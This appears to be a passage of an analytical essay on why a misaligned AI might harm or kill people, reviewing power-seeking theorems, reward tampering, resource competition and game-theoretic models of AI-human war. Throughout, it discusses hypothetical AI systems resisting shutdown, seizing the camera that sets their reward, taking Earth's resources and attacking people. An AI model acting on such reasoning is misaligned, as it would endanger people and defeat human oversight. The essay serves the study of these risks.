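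A commenter on the essay replied that the servant's real objective would still be an imperfect measure of satisfied requests. The servant might fetch coffee perfectly while breeding creatures in the basement that make endless easy requests. That example is far-fetched, but good conduct on each errand is only weak evidence about what the servant would do to secure a steady supply of requests.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

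Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, later criticised both sides of the 2019 debate for neglecting how the answer depends on the machine's environment. He thought they should debate how likely it is, for a given environment and range of possible objectives, that seeking power is optimal or that a machine learns to do it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies this in Markov decision processes. These are simple models of a world with a finite set of states, in which an agent's actions determine the chances of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

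Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off permanently or enter a workshop, choose one of three jobs and do that job for ever. The first option has one possible final state and the second has three.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, it is

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, *V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from there, and the average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The workshop has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

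This shows only that the workshop is a good place for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. We can find out what agents with particular goals would do by assigning any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, to the four final states in every possible order. "Off" gets the 10 in six of the 24 orders and one of the jobs gets it in the other 18, so a patient agent enters the workshop in three quarters of the orders.

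Symmetry makes the result general. For every assignment of rewards in which "off" is best, swapping the rewards for "off" and the first job gives a partner assignment in which the first job is best, which favours staying on. The workshop's two other jobs add assignments that favour staying on and have no partner that favours shutdown. The same proof works whenever one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another.

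Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many shuffles favour each action. One action counts as better than another for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards they start with, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the other, so a bare majority or even a tie is enough. The count gives every shuffle equal weight, though they acknowledge that some are more likely than others to turn up in practice.

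The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A machine that maximised only its next reward would compare the reward for "off" with the reward for standing in the workshop doorway, and with shuffled rewards it would be equally likely to prefer either. Turner and colleagues apply the long-run result to Pac-Man. Under most reward functions, a patient player avoids the ghosts because staying alive leaves more final states within reach, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

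Seeking power is not always optimal, even in these models. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour on the way to most of the places worth reaching. The paper also says that its theorems don't prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. Real systems rarely have optimal policies, and they usually see only part of their situation.

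For the question of rivalry, the more important limit is that the theorems include no people. Shutdown is just a state the machine can enter, and nobody in the model wants it to go there. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why this would happen.

An earlier model, which Thorstad (2024) discusses in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, comes closer to including people. The model, from a 2015 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions and tries to maximise the sum of their values. It has no reason to preserve a region to which it is indifferent, and it prefers to drain one if the resources would do more for its goal elsewhere. People who lived in such a region would be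 in serious danger. But this result assumes that the agent is indifferent to what happens there, and Thorstad objects that this has to be argued for.

### Counting states

The workshop result depends on treating "off" as one state. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced it with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the machine would stay forever, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If the junction led to ten sheep-counting states and three jobs, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases, so most reward functions would favour going there.

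Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If machines would go to Dreamland, people could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated machine would instead treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

A reasonable answer is that developers reward machines for results in the world, such as delivered parcels or working code, and very rarely for which sheep they count. Most of the objectives that people train for would therefore treat Dreamland as a single outcome and distinguish many outcomes among the jobs. But this answer relies on facts about training, which are not part of the theorems.

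Thorstad makes the same point against the shuffling argument. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible person who would rather rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he was lucky to avoid becoming that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create more wicked arrangements, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to have ended up with one. The same would be true of a machine that had learned reasonably well from reasonably good training.

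Turner and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Another comment on *Fetch The Coffee!* compares the theorems to a proof that typing random characters into a certain computer would probably make it explode. Even if you never type at random, you would want to know what sets it off before you started work. On this view, the theorems are a sensible reason to choose objectives carefully, but they don't supply a probability that careful people will fail.

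### How much power

Thorstad's most useful contribution is to separate three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: there are some things, such as power, that would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

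Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So something can help an agent achieve its goals (Goal Realization) without the agent pursuing it whenever it can (Goal Pursuit). Many people also pursue money without trying to control the world, partly because they would fail but also because most of them don't want to.

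In his view, the theorems don't show that a machine would try to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown would only explain why people couldn't easily stop a machine that was already trying. Power in the technical sense doesn't show that it would try either, because an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options.

He may be too quick to treat resistance to shutdown as a later problem. Omohundro's robot at first wants only to stay plugged in, but if it predicts that the engineer will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently. How much power a machine needs depends on how hard people try to stop it. An arms race could begin this way even if the machine had no use for anything people owned, although a machine that gave people enough weight would still give up at some point.

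The case for worry can also rest on a weaker claim than one about "a wide range" of agents. In Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad quotes, it is enough that some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways and that the problem then grows until everyone is disempowered. Even one system could do this if it were capable enough. But anyone who argues this has to explain why that particular system would have such a goal, and it no longer helps much that instrumental convergence applies to many agents.

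In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices a rational agent would lean towards if its desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's present desires. Thorstad reports a third, towards keeping options open. This list is much shorter than Omohundro's and includes no general bias towards gaining power over people.

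Keeping options open needn't be bad for people either. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He adds that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. Still, someone who can switch a machine off adds an element of chance to its plans, and someone who can rewrite its objective threatens its desires. The biases Gallow describes could therefore give a machine some reason to interfere with people, but we can infer little from them about how strong that reason would be compared with everything else the machine cared about.

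Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's negative results depend on drawing desires at random from all possible desires, which no developer does. They don't claim that this objection is enough to save the thesis. A goal that developers choose and train might be more dangerous than a random one, because useful work in the real world often takes money, time and computing power, or safer, because developers would reject machines that behaved badly. They recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have.

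The coffee robot shows that a machine can become someone's rival without wanting to beat anyone, because the robot and the person can't both have the final say over whether the robot keeps running. Bales and colleagues think large-scale power-seeking could lead to conflict in the same way, "as competition arises for resources and influence".

If the person can no longer switch the robot off, the robot has no further reason to act against them, whereas a sufficiently competitive machine would still accept a loss itself to make them worse off. This is only limited comfort, because a machine with a large enough goal might keep finding people in its way. Even people who could do nothing to stop it might occupy land or consume energy that it could use for its goal.

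## Taking the resources people live on, and the cost of sparing them

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a superintelligence indifferent to people would kill everyone in the course of gathering energy. In *But why would the AI kill us* (2023), he recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. If he is right, a machine could burn all life on Earth for a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of solar energy, then put solar panels on the cleared land.

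A machine that maximises its resources would have a reason to kill everybody even if it gained only ten days of sunlight by doing so. The universe is expanding and galaxies keep passing out of reach, so the machine can gather slightly more resources for every day it saves.

The machine could also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would then freeze without the machine touching anyone. One commenter doubted that the solar system had enough usable material for this. Another replied that Mercury, Venus and Mars, spread into a layer a metre thick, would more than cover the Sun's surface.

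Soares argues that a machine seeking energy would harvest the biosphere even though space holds far more energy than the Earth. The machine can take both the biosphere and the Sun, and it gains by doing so as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the harvesting uses. He adds that people, if left alone, might build a second superintelligence. In the energy argument, the machine and people are rivals for energy, but the machine has no competitive motive, since it would treat an uninhabited forest the same way.

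### The camera and the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning agents, machines that learn which actions earn them the most numerical reward.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. The agent's experience so far fits both the theory that its reward follows the box and the theory that its reward follows the camera. An advanced agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would find that its reward matched the number on the paper, and from then on it would try to make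 the camera see a 1 for ever, whatever was happening to the world.

Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make this less likely, so people would have to compete with it "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". Cohen and colleagues expect people to lose. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that people would then have no energy left to grow food.

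Suppose the Earth has 40 units of energy. Without protection, the camera is certain to fail at some point, and each unit the agent uses to protect it halves the chance that it ever fails. After 39 units, that chance is about 2 in a trillion, and the last unit lowers it to about 1 in a trillion. If people need the last unit to live, the agent gains about a trillionth of its highest possible score by taking it. An agent that cares only about this score will take the unit, but one that also values people's survival at a billionth of the highest score will leave it. Competition for finite energy is therefore fatal to people only if more energy always helps the agent's objective and nothing else in the objective outweighs that help.

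Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent can interfere with its own feedback, that it has no strong built-in convictions about where its reward comes from, and that it will run a test when it would lose little by doing so. It must also be able to gain enormous power and beat people in a direct contest. In the original paper, they discuss ways of avoiding the problem, such as making the agent care only about the near future (myopia) and training it to imitate people, but they have concerns about each.

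Their argument applies to agents that plan to maximise future reward. Training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will plan this way, just as evolution didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

### The price of leaving people alone

Paul Christiano replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us* that Soares should have asked how much a machine would gain by killing people. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the machine's resources.

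Let *c* be the share of its resources that the machine loses by sparing people. Let *v* be the weight it gives to their survival, on a scale where having all the resources is worth 1. If the machine's success at its goal rises in proportion to its resources, killing people scores 1 and sparing them scores 1 − *c* + *v*. It spares them if *v* is greater than *c*.

Soares and Christiano can both accept this rule. Soares describes a machine for which *v* is exactly zero, so it would not spare people if *c* were even slightly above zero. Christiano argues that when *c* is a billionth, almost any preference about people would decide whether they are spared. That includes a slight preference for their deaths, which would make *v* negative.

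Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the slogan about atoms, also thinks a machine would give up very little by sparing people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he considers a machine that leaves a gap in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight can still reach the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres on a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. The disc covers about 0.45 billionths of the sphere, so the machine would lose that fraction of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive could take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

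Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford to give the money away, but that isn't a reason to do it. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would protect humanity even from a machine that didn't care about people. He is right, since a small *c* isn't enough to protect them when *v* is zero.

Christiano thinks that to spare people, the machine would mainly have to slow its industry enough to keep the Earth habitable, and that the sunlight it gave up would matter less. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year. For a machine with ten billion years ahead of it, a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time.

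A less patient machine would lose more by waiting. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, it loses about 0.4% of everything it values when it waits a month. A machine with a rival could lose still more, because the rival might take territory during that month. The table uses a 5% loss to illustrate the case with a rival.

| What the machine gives up | Cost *c*, which *v* must exceed | Equivalent for someone with $170 billion |
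|---|---|---|
| Sunlight for the Earth | 0.45 billionths | $77 |
| Christiano's higher estimate | 1 billionth | $170 |
| A month, discounting the future by 5% a year | 0.4% | about $700 million |
| A month, with a rival AI that exploits the delay | 5% | $8.5 billion |

A machine that valued people's survival at a millionth of the value of everything would spare them in the first two cases and kill them in the other two. The rival raises the weight needed to spare them from a billionth to a twentieth, a 50-million-fold increase. Competition could therefore cause a catastrophe even if the competitors were not hostile to people.

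Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Moving a few days faster barely increases what the AI systems get in total, but it can give one of them a much larger share. His second reason is that fairly weak AI systems might kill many people while taking over, because they carry out threats or have no gentler way to make sure people can't fight back. His third is that the systems might have preferences that conflict with human survival. They might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be in a hurry to colonise space, or dislike people.

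Christiano thinks it possible that an AI would be completely indifferent to people and kill them for their resources, but less likely than any of these. Overall, his personal judgement was that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, though he said he hadn't thought about the question very much.

### Keeping people for what they produce

As Richards and colleagues point out, AI systems depend on people for now, so *c* could be negative at first. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the phrase "potential murder-suicide" for killing everyone before the machines can supply themselves.

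*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that this dependence could protect people in the long run as well. It models a superintelligence that lives by taking what people produce. If people can flee, taking too much drives them away and lowers the superintelligence's future income, so it takes less. If they are trapped, it still takes only part of what they produce, provided it values future income enough, because that income depends on their continued output. People can also threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would make robbing them unprofitable.

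A simple version of the patience argument uses invented numbers. People produce 100 units a year. The machine can take all 100 once, after which people starve, or take 40 every year forever. If it values next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's, the yearly 40 is worth 40/(1 − *d*) in total. That is more than 100 if *d* is above 0.6, so a machine that isn't very impatient lets people live.

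But if the machine could use the same land and sunlight to produce 50 a year without people, killing them would give it 100 now and 50 in every later year, compared with 40 a year if it let them live. It would then get more by killing them, however patient it was.

Yudkowsky makes this objection to the hope that people could trade with superintelligences. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, the countries Freedonia and Sylvania each need 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both with less labour, but by swapping 30 buns for 15 hotdogs it saves one of its 26 hours of labour, and Sylvania saves five of its 50. The example assumes that Sylvania and its workers continue to exist. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from the trade than it would from taking Sylvania's land.

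After the car was invented, horses could still do useful work, but that work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Under the economic model, people have protection only while machines still need human labour.

Christiano suggests a stranger reason for sparing people. In a world where people kept control, they could run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believed they had won, and give real resources to the ones that treated the simulated people kindly. A machine that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was, and expected a millionth of the universe as its reward for kindness, its expected gain would be a billionth of the universe, just enough to make up for giving up a billionth to spare people. Soares also thinks a machine might plausibly save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't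 think this is what people have in mind when they ask why an AI would kill them.

### Caring a little

Christiano thinks people's survival could depend on whether an AI gives them even a billionth or a trillionth of its concern. A trillionth of humanity's total income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks preferences usually form in a messy way, and he doesn't know of a plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it.

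Soares agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling people, but he expected it to satisfy that preference with an optimised imitation, and he counted this as killing us. He also expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he was less worried than Christiano about long fights over resources. He said the post was meant only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do, and added a sentence at the top saying so.

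The weight *v* protects people only if nothing else would satisfy the same preference better, and an imitation might. Suppose a machine sets aside a billionth of its resources for happy, humanlike creatures. If those resources could produce a hundred times as much happiness in creatures it designed as in the existing population, it would replace the population. To protect the people who already exist, its preference would have to be about them in particular.

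In a later exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and alter them to suit its own tastes. But he and Yudkowsky remained pessimistic in 2025, when they published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They then describe ways in which this could go badly:

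- It grants every wish within a small budget of energy, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It enforces the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes. They think an AI probably wouldn't pick up such a preference, and that if it did, its other preferences would distort that one. They compare this with people who want to preserve nature but would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children.

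This is a good argument against expecting a small amount of goodwill to produce a happy future, but a weaker argument that everyone would die. In several of their examples, people survive under a bad or eccentric ruler, which is a catastrophe only in the sense that they have lost control. Leaving people alone also takes less understanding than making them flourish. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings without wanting to do anything for them. Such an AI would not want to create people, but it would avoid harming those who already existed.

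Another commenter asked why current language models, which seem to care about people, weren't evidence against Soares's view. Soares answered that a system can predict what a caring person would say without caring, and that even real concern might be for things that usually, but not always, go together with human welfare. Both are possible, but neither is a reason to think an AI would give existing people exactly zero weight.

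In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, at first estimated a 50% chance that misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. He later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he expected large fractions of people to die but thought extinction unlikely. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also thought that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% probably shouldn't make much difference to what anyone does now.

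### An Earth too hot to live on

Christiano thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Heat alone could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If machines used 600 times as much energy as people do now, from a source such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. On a simple calculation that ignores other changes to the climate, this would warm the surface by about 7°C. Three more doublings of energy use would bring the warming to about 45°C, and hardly anyone could survive outdoors.

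As with the plants of the Late Devonian, it is hard to say whether this would be rivalry. One could say that people and machines both need the atmosphere's limited capacity to carry heat away, but what people need is for the machines not to use it.

One test for rivalry over resources is whether the machines would gain anything if people had never existed. In Soares's example of the biosphere, they might, because people eat food and occupy land that could supply energy. In the overheated world they would gain almost nothing, since human bodies give off less than one of those 120,000 terawatts, so the overheating is best classed as a side effect. If the machines drained rivers to cool their computers, however, they would be competing with people for drinking water.

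The deaths can be a side effect even when the machine takes the resource deliberately. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The earlier test of the two bombers gives the same result, because the Dyson sphere would work just as well if everyone somehow survived without sunlight. Burning people's bodies for fuel is different, because the machine would be using the people themselves.

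The machines could avoid overheating the Earth by moving their industry into space, so sparing people would only delay them. But they would have to act early. If their energy use doubled every year from the present human level, warming would reach 7°C in a little over nine years and 45°C three years later.

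## People as a threat, and war that leaves both sides worse off

A machine with no use for anything people own might still attack them because they can switch it off, rewrite its objective or build other machines. "Fear" here means only that the machine expects to achieve less of its objective while people are free to act, whether or not it feels anything.

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that one danger people pose to a superintelligence is that they might build a second one. He says that getting rid of people early would probably be easier than protecting everything the machine owns against whatever they build next.

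The machine could stop people from building things without killing them, by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and watching for new ones. People would survive but permanently lose control of their future. So Soares's argument better supports the claim that the machine would disarm people than the claim that it would kill them, unless disarming them is much slower or less reliable.

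In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2025) says that the best-known writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro and Russell, have concentrated on a machine that carries out its assigned objective in an unforeseen and disastrous way. He thinks they have neglected the danger of a machine that comes to see humanity as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate it.

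This seems unfair to at least Omohundro and Russell. Omohundro's chess robot resists the engineer who wants to unplug it, and Russell's coffee robot attacks a bystander who might switch it off. But both stories describe what the machine would do to people, with little about how people and the machine would respond to each other. Totschnig describes a situation in which each side is vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. He argues that trying to keep an AGI under control might therefore cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

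The coffee robot shows how this could happen. With a reward of 1 and a 5% chance of a shutdown, as before, the robot gains by resisting people only if resistance works at least 96% of the time. If people raise the chance of a shutdown to 90%, resisting is worthwhile even if it works only 11% of the time, because the robot would otherwise have only a 10% chance of getting its reward.

Better controls should also make resistance less likely to work. If they cut the robot's chance of success to 1%, it does better to submit, so the danger comes from controls that threaten the robot but can't stop it.

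### Why enemies usually do better to make a deal

If each side can badly hurt the other, both have a reason to avoid a fight. Starting from this idea, the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to a risky and costly war. An explanation of a war therefore has to cover both the conflict of interest and why the two sides failed to settle.

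In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities. Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's energy and computing power. If they fight, the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. The AI can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and people can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7, and people the rest, is better than war for both. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

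In Goldstein's own version, war destroys a fraction of the prize instead of imposing a fixed loss on each side. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the AI can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and people can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the possible deals give the AI between 0.48 and 0.68.

Both sides prefer a peaceful split of 0.6 and 0.4 to a war worth 0.5 and 0.3, so the conflict as a whole is not zero-sum. Dividing the prize peacefully is zero-sum, though, since any increase in the AI's share comes out of humanity's.

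A wish to win wouldn't necessarily cause a war either. Suppose the AI cares only about its lead over people. War gives it an expected lead of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and so does a peaceful split of 0.6 and 0.4. It will therefore accept any share above 0.6, and people are still willing to give it up to 0.7. This range of acceptable splits disappears only if people also care about nothing but the lead. The game is then zero-sum, and the waste doesn't matter to either side because war reduces both shares by the same amount.

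### Disagreeing about who would win

A deal is harder to reach when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. If the AI thinks it has a 0.85 chance, it demands at least 0.75. People who put its chance at 0.6 offer at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. The table gives some other cases, with each side still losing 0.1 from war.

| AI's estimate of its chance | People's estimate of the AI's chance | AI demands at least | People offer at most | Is a deal possible? |
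|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |

A deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate of that chance by less than the total losses from the war, which are 0.2 here. If the war would be more destructive, a deal is possible even with a larger gap between the estimates.

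Goldstein thinks AI and humanity would find it unusually hard to judge their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. There has never been a war between people and AI, the main battles might be over computer networks instead of land, and a biological weapon that kills people might not harm a machine. Developers also know little about how a trained system arrives at its plans.

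Goldstein acknowledges that the two sides might still agree about their chances, just as two people who know nothing about either boxer may both call a fight even. But he expects AI systems and people to interpret evidence differently, and he thinks many people will be overconfident because they can't imagine an AI as anything but a docile servant. These people, shown in the last row of the table, are sure they would win, so they offer almost nothing.

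The two sides can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because both gain by exaggerating. If an AI that knew its chance of winning was 0.6 convinced people that it was 0.85, they would be willing to offer as much as 0.95. People therefore have good reason to doubt the AI even when it is honest. The AI may also lose an advantage by proving that it has it. If it showed that it could break into the power grid, for example, engineers would fix the weakness.

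Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI systems. These should help, although a test that revealed a frightening new ability might also persuade people to attack before that ability grew.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are, if one expects to become much stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. The AI has a 0.3 chance of winning now and will have a 0.9 chance next year. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

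If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, they get at most 1 this year, and only if the AI lets them have the whole prize. Next year the AI can insist on at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves people at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so people do better to attack now.

Both sides would be better off if the AI could make a binding promise to take only 0.3 each year. People would get 1.4 in total instead of 1.3, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from a war this year. But nobody could hold the AI to its promise, and next year it could get at least 0.8 by threatening to fight.

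With these numbers, people have to attack only if the AI's chance will rise above 0.8. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift, and he worries most about sudden ones. More data and computing power improve AI systems fairly predictably, but some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems that help design their successors could speed up progress. Goldstein compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The side growing stronger may also expect such an attack and strike first.

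Power can also shift away from the AI if people are about to build a second superintelligence that will take their side. If we swap the two sides in the example, the AI attacks while it still has a 0.7 chance of winning. This makes Soares's argument more troubling when applied to moderately strong machines, because humanity cannot promise that no company or government will ever build another superintelligence.

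Some deals between people and an AI would shift power from one side to the other. An AI that accepted an off switch would have less to bargain with when people asked for the next concession. Giving it a right to improve itself would have the opposite effect. Goldstein thinks compromise on either issue would be unusually difficult.

An off switch is also hard to divide. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes don't provide a separate explanation for war, because the real difficulty is commitment. The two sides could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for the switch, with a 0.6 chance for the AI. However, the loser could reject the result and fight anyway.

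Shifts in power often end peacefully, as when the United States overtook Britain. People could also slow the growth of AI abilities, as Goldstein suggests, so that each year's change is too small to justify an attack. This would be easiest before any AI is strong enough to resist.

### Keeping a war limited

Even enemies who have started fighting usually don't use all the force they could. Goldstein models the choice of how much to use as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

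If a side expects the other to show restraint, its own restraint is worth 0.4 and total war is worth 0.3, so it prefers restraint. If the other side wages total war, restraint is worth 0 and total war is worth 0.1. A side that thinks the other will show restraint with probability *q* therefore values its own restraint at 0.4*q* and total war at 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Restraint is better only when *q* is above one half. Two sides that would both prefer a limited war could therefore destroy each other because neither was confident enough that the other would show restraint.

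Schelling thought that enemies solve this problem with focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognise. Examples are a coastline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose, as when each country spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

Goldstein fears that people and AI systems would have few such similarities. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and any copy of it might be able to fight. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing one another. He suggests creating similarities, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

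The list of computers suggests that the problem may be less serious. Large data centres and chip factories are expensive, conspicuous and hard to replace, so a machine that relied on them would have something to lose. A machine that could copy itself to ordinary computers all over the world would have less to lose. In any case, missing focal points explain why a war might escalate but don't explain why it would start.

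### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more pessimistic about the starting point. They consider moderately powerful AI systems, which people can't reliably control but which can't reliably defeat people. Each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

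| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Like the dispute over the prize, the game isn't zero-sum.

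*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, separates two reasons for attacking in games like this prisoner's dilemma. "Greed" is what a player gains by attacking someone who is peaceful, which is 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000 in this game. "Fear" is what a player avoids losing by attacking someone who attacks, which is 1,000 − 0 = 1,000. Both terms describe payoffs, so they can apply even to an indifferent machine. Because greed is positive in the prisoner's dilemma, a machine would attack even if it were certain that people would not. In the game about limited war, greed is −0.1 and fear is 0.1, so only fear could lead either side to choose total war.

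Much therefore depends on the 5,000 payoff for a successful attack, which reflects Salib and Goldstein's assumptions that the attacker can use whatever the loser would have used and that attacking has an advantage over defending. If the AI relied on people to run its power stations, a successful attack might be worth only 2,500, and the AI would then have no reason to attack people it trusted. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

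The two sides also can't negotiate in this game, so it has no equivalent of the 0.6 and 0.4 split. Salib and Goldstein attribute this partly to the law, which treats AI systems as property. A company has a strong incentive to replace an AI that pursues its own goals. The company gets the benefit of replacing it, but everyone may suffer if the AI fights back. Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI won't help much, because it already expects its owner to delete or reprogram it.

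### Giving machines something to lose

One remedy might be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein show that this works only for some payoffs. Suppose people keep exploiting an AI but treat it well enough that its payoff from obeying is 1,500, and they get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. People also prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

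The arrangement requires people to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which they can't do if they have 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will respect a right that requires them to give up a lot, especially if they can see the AI growing stronger.

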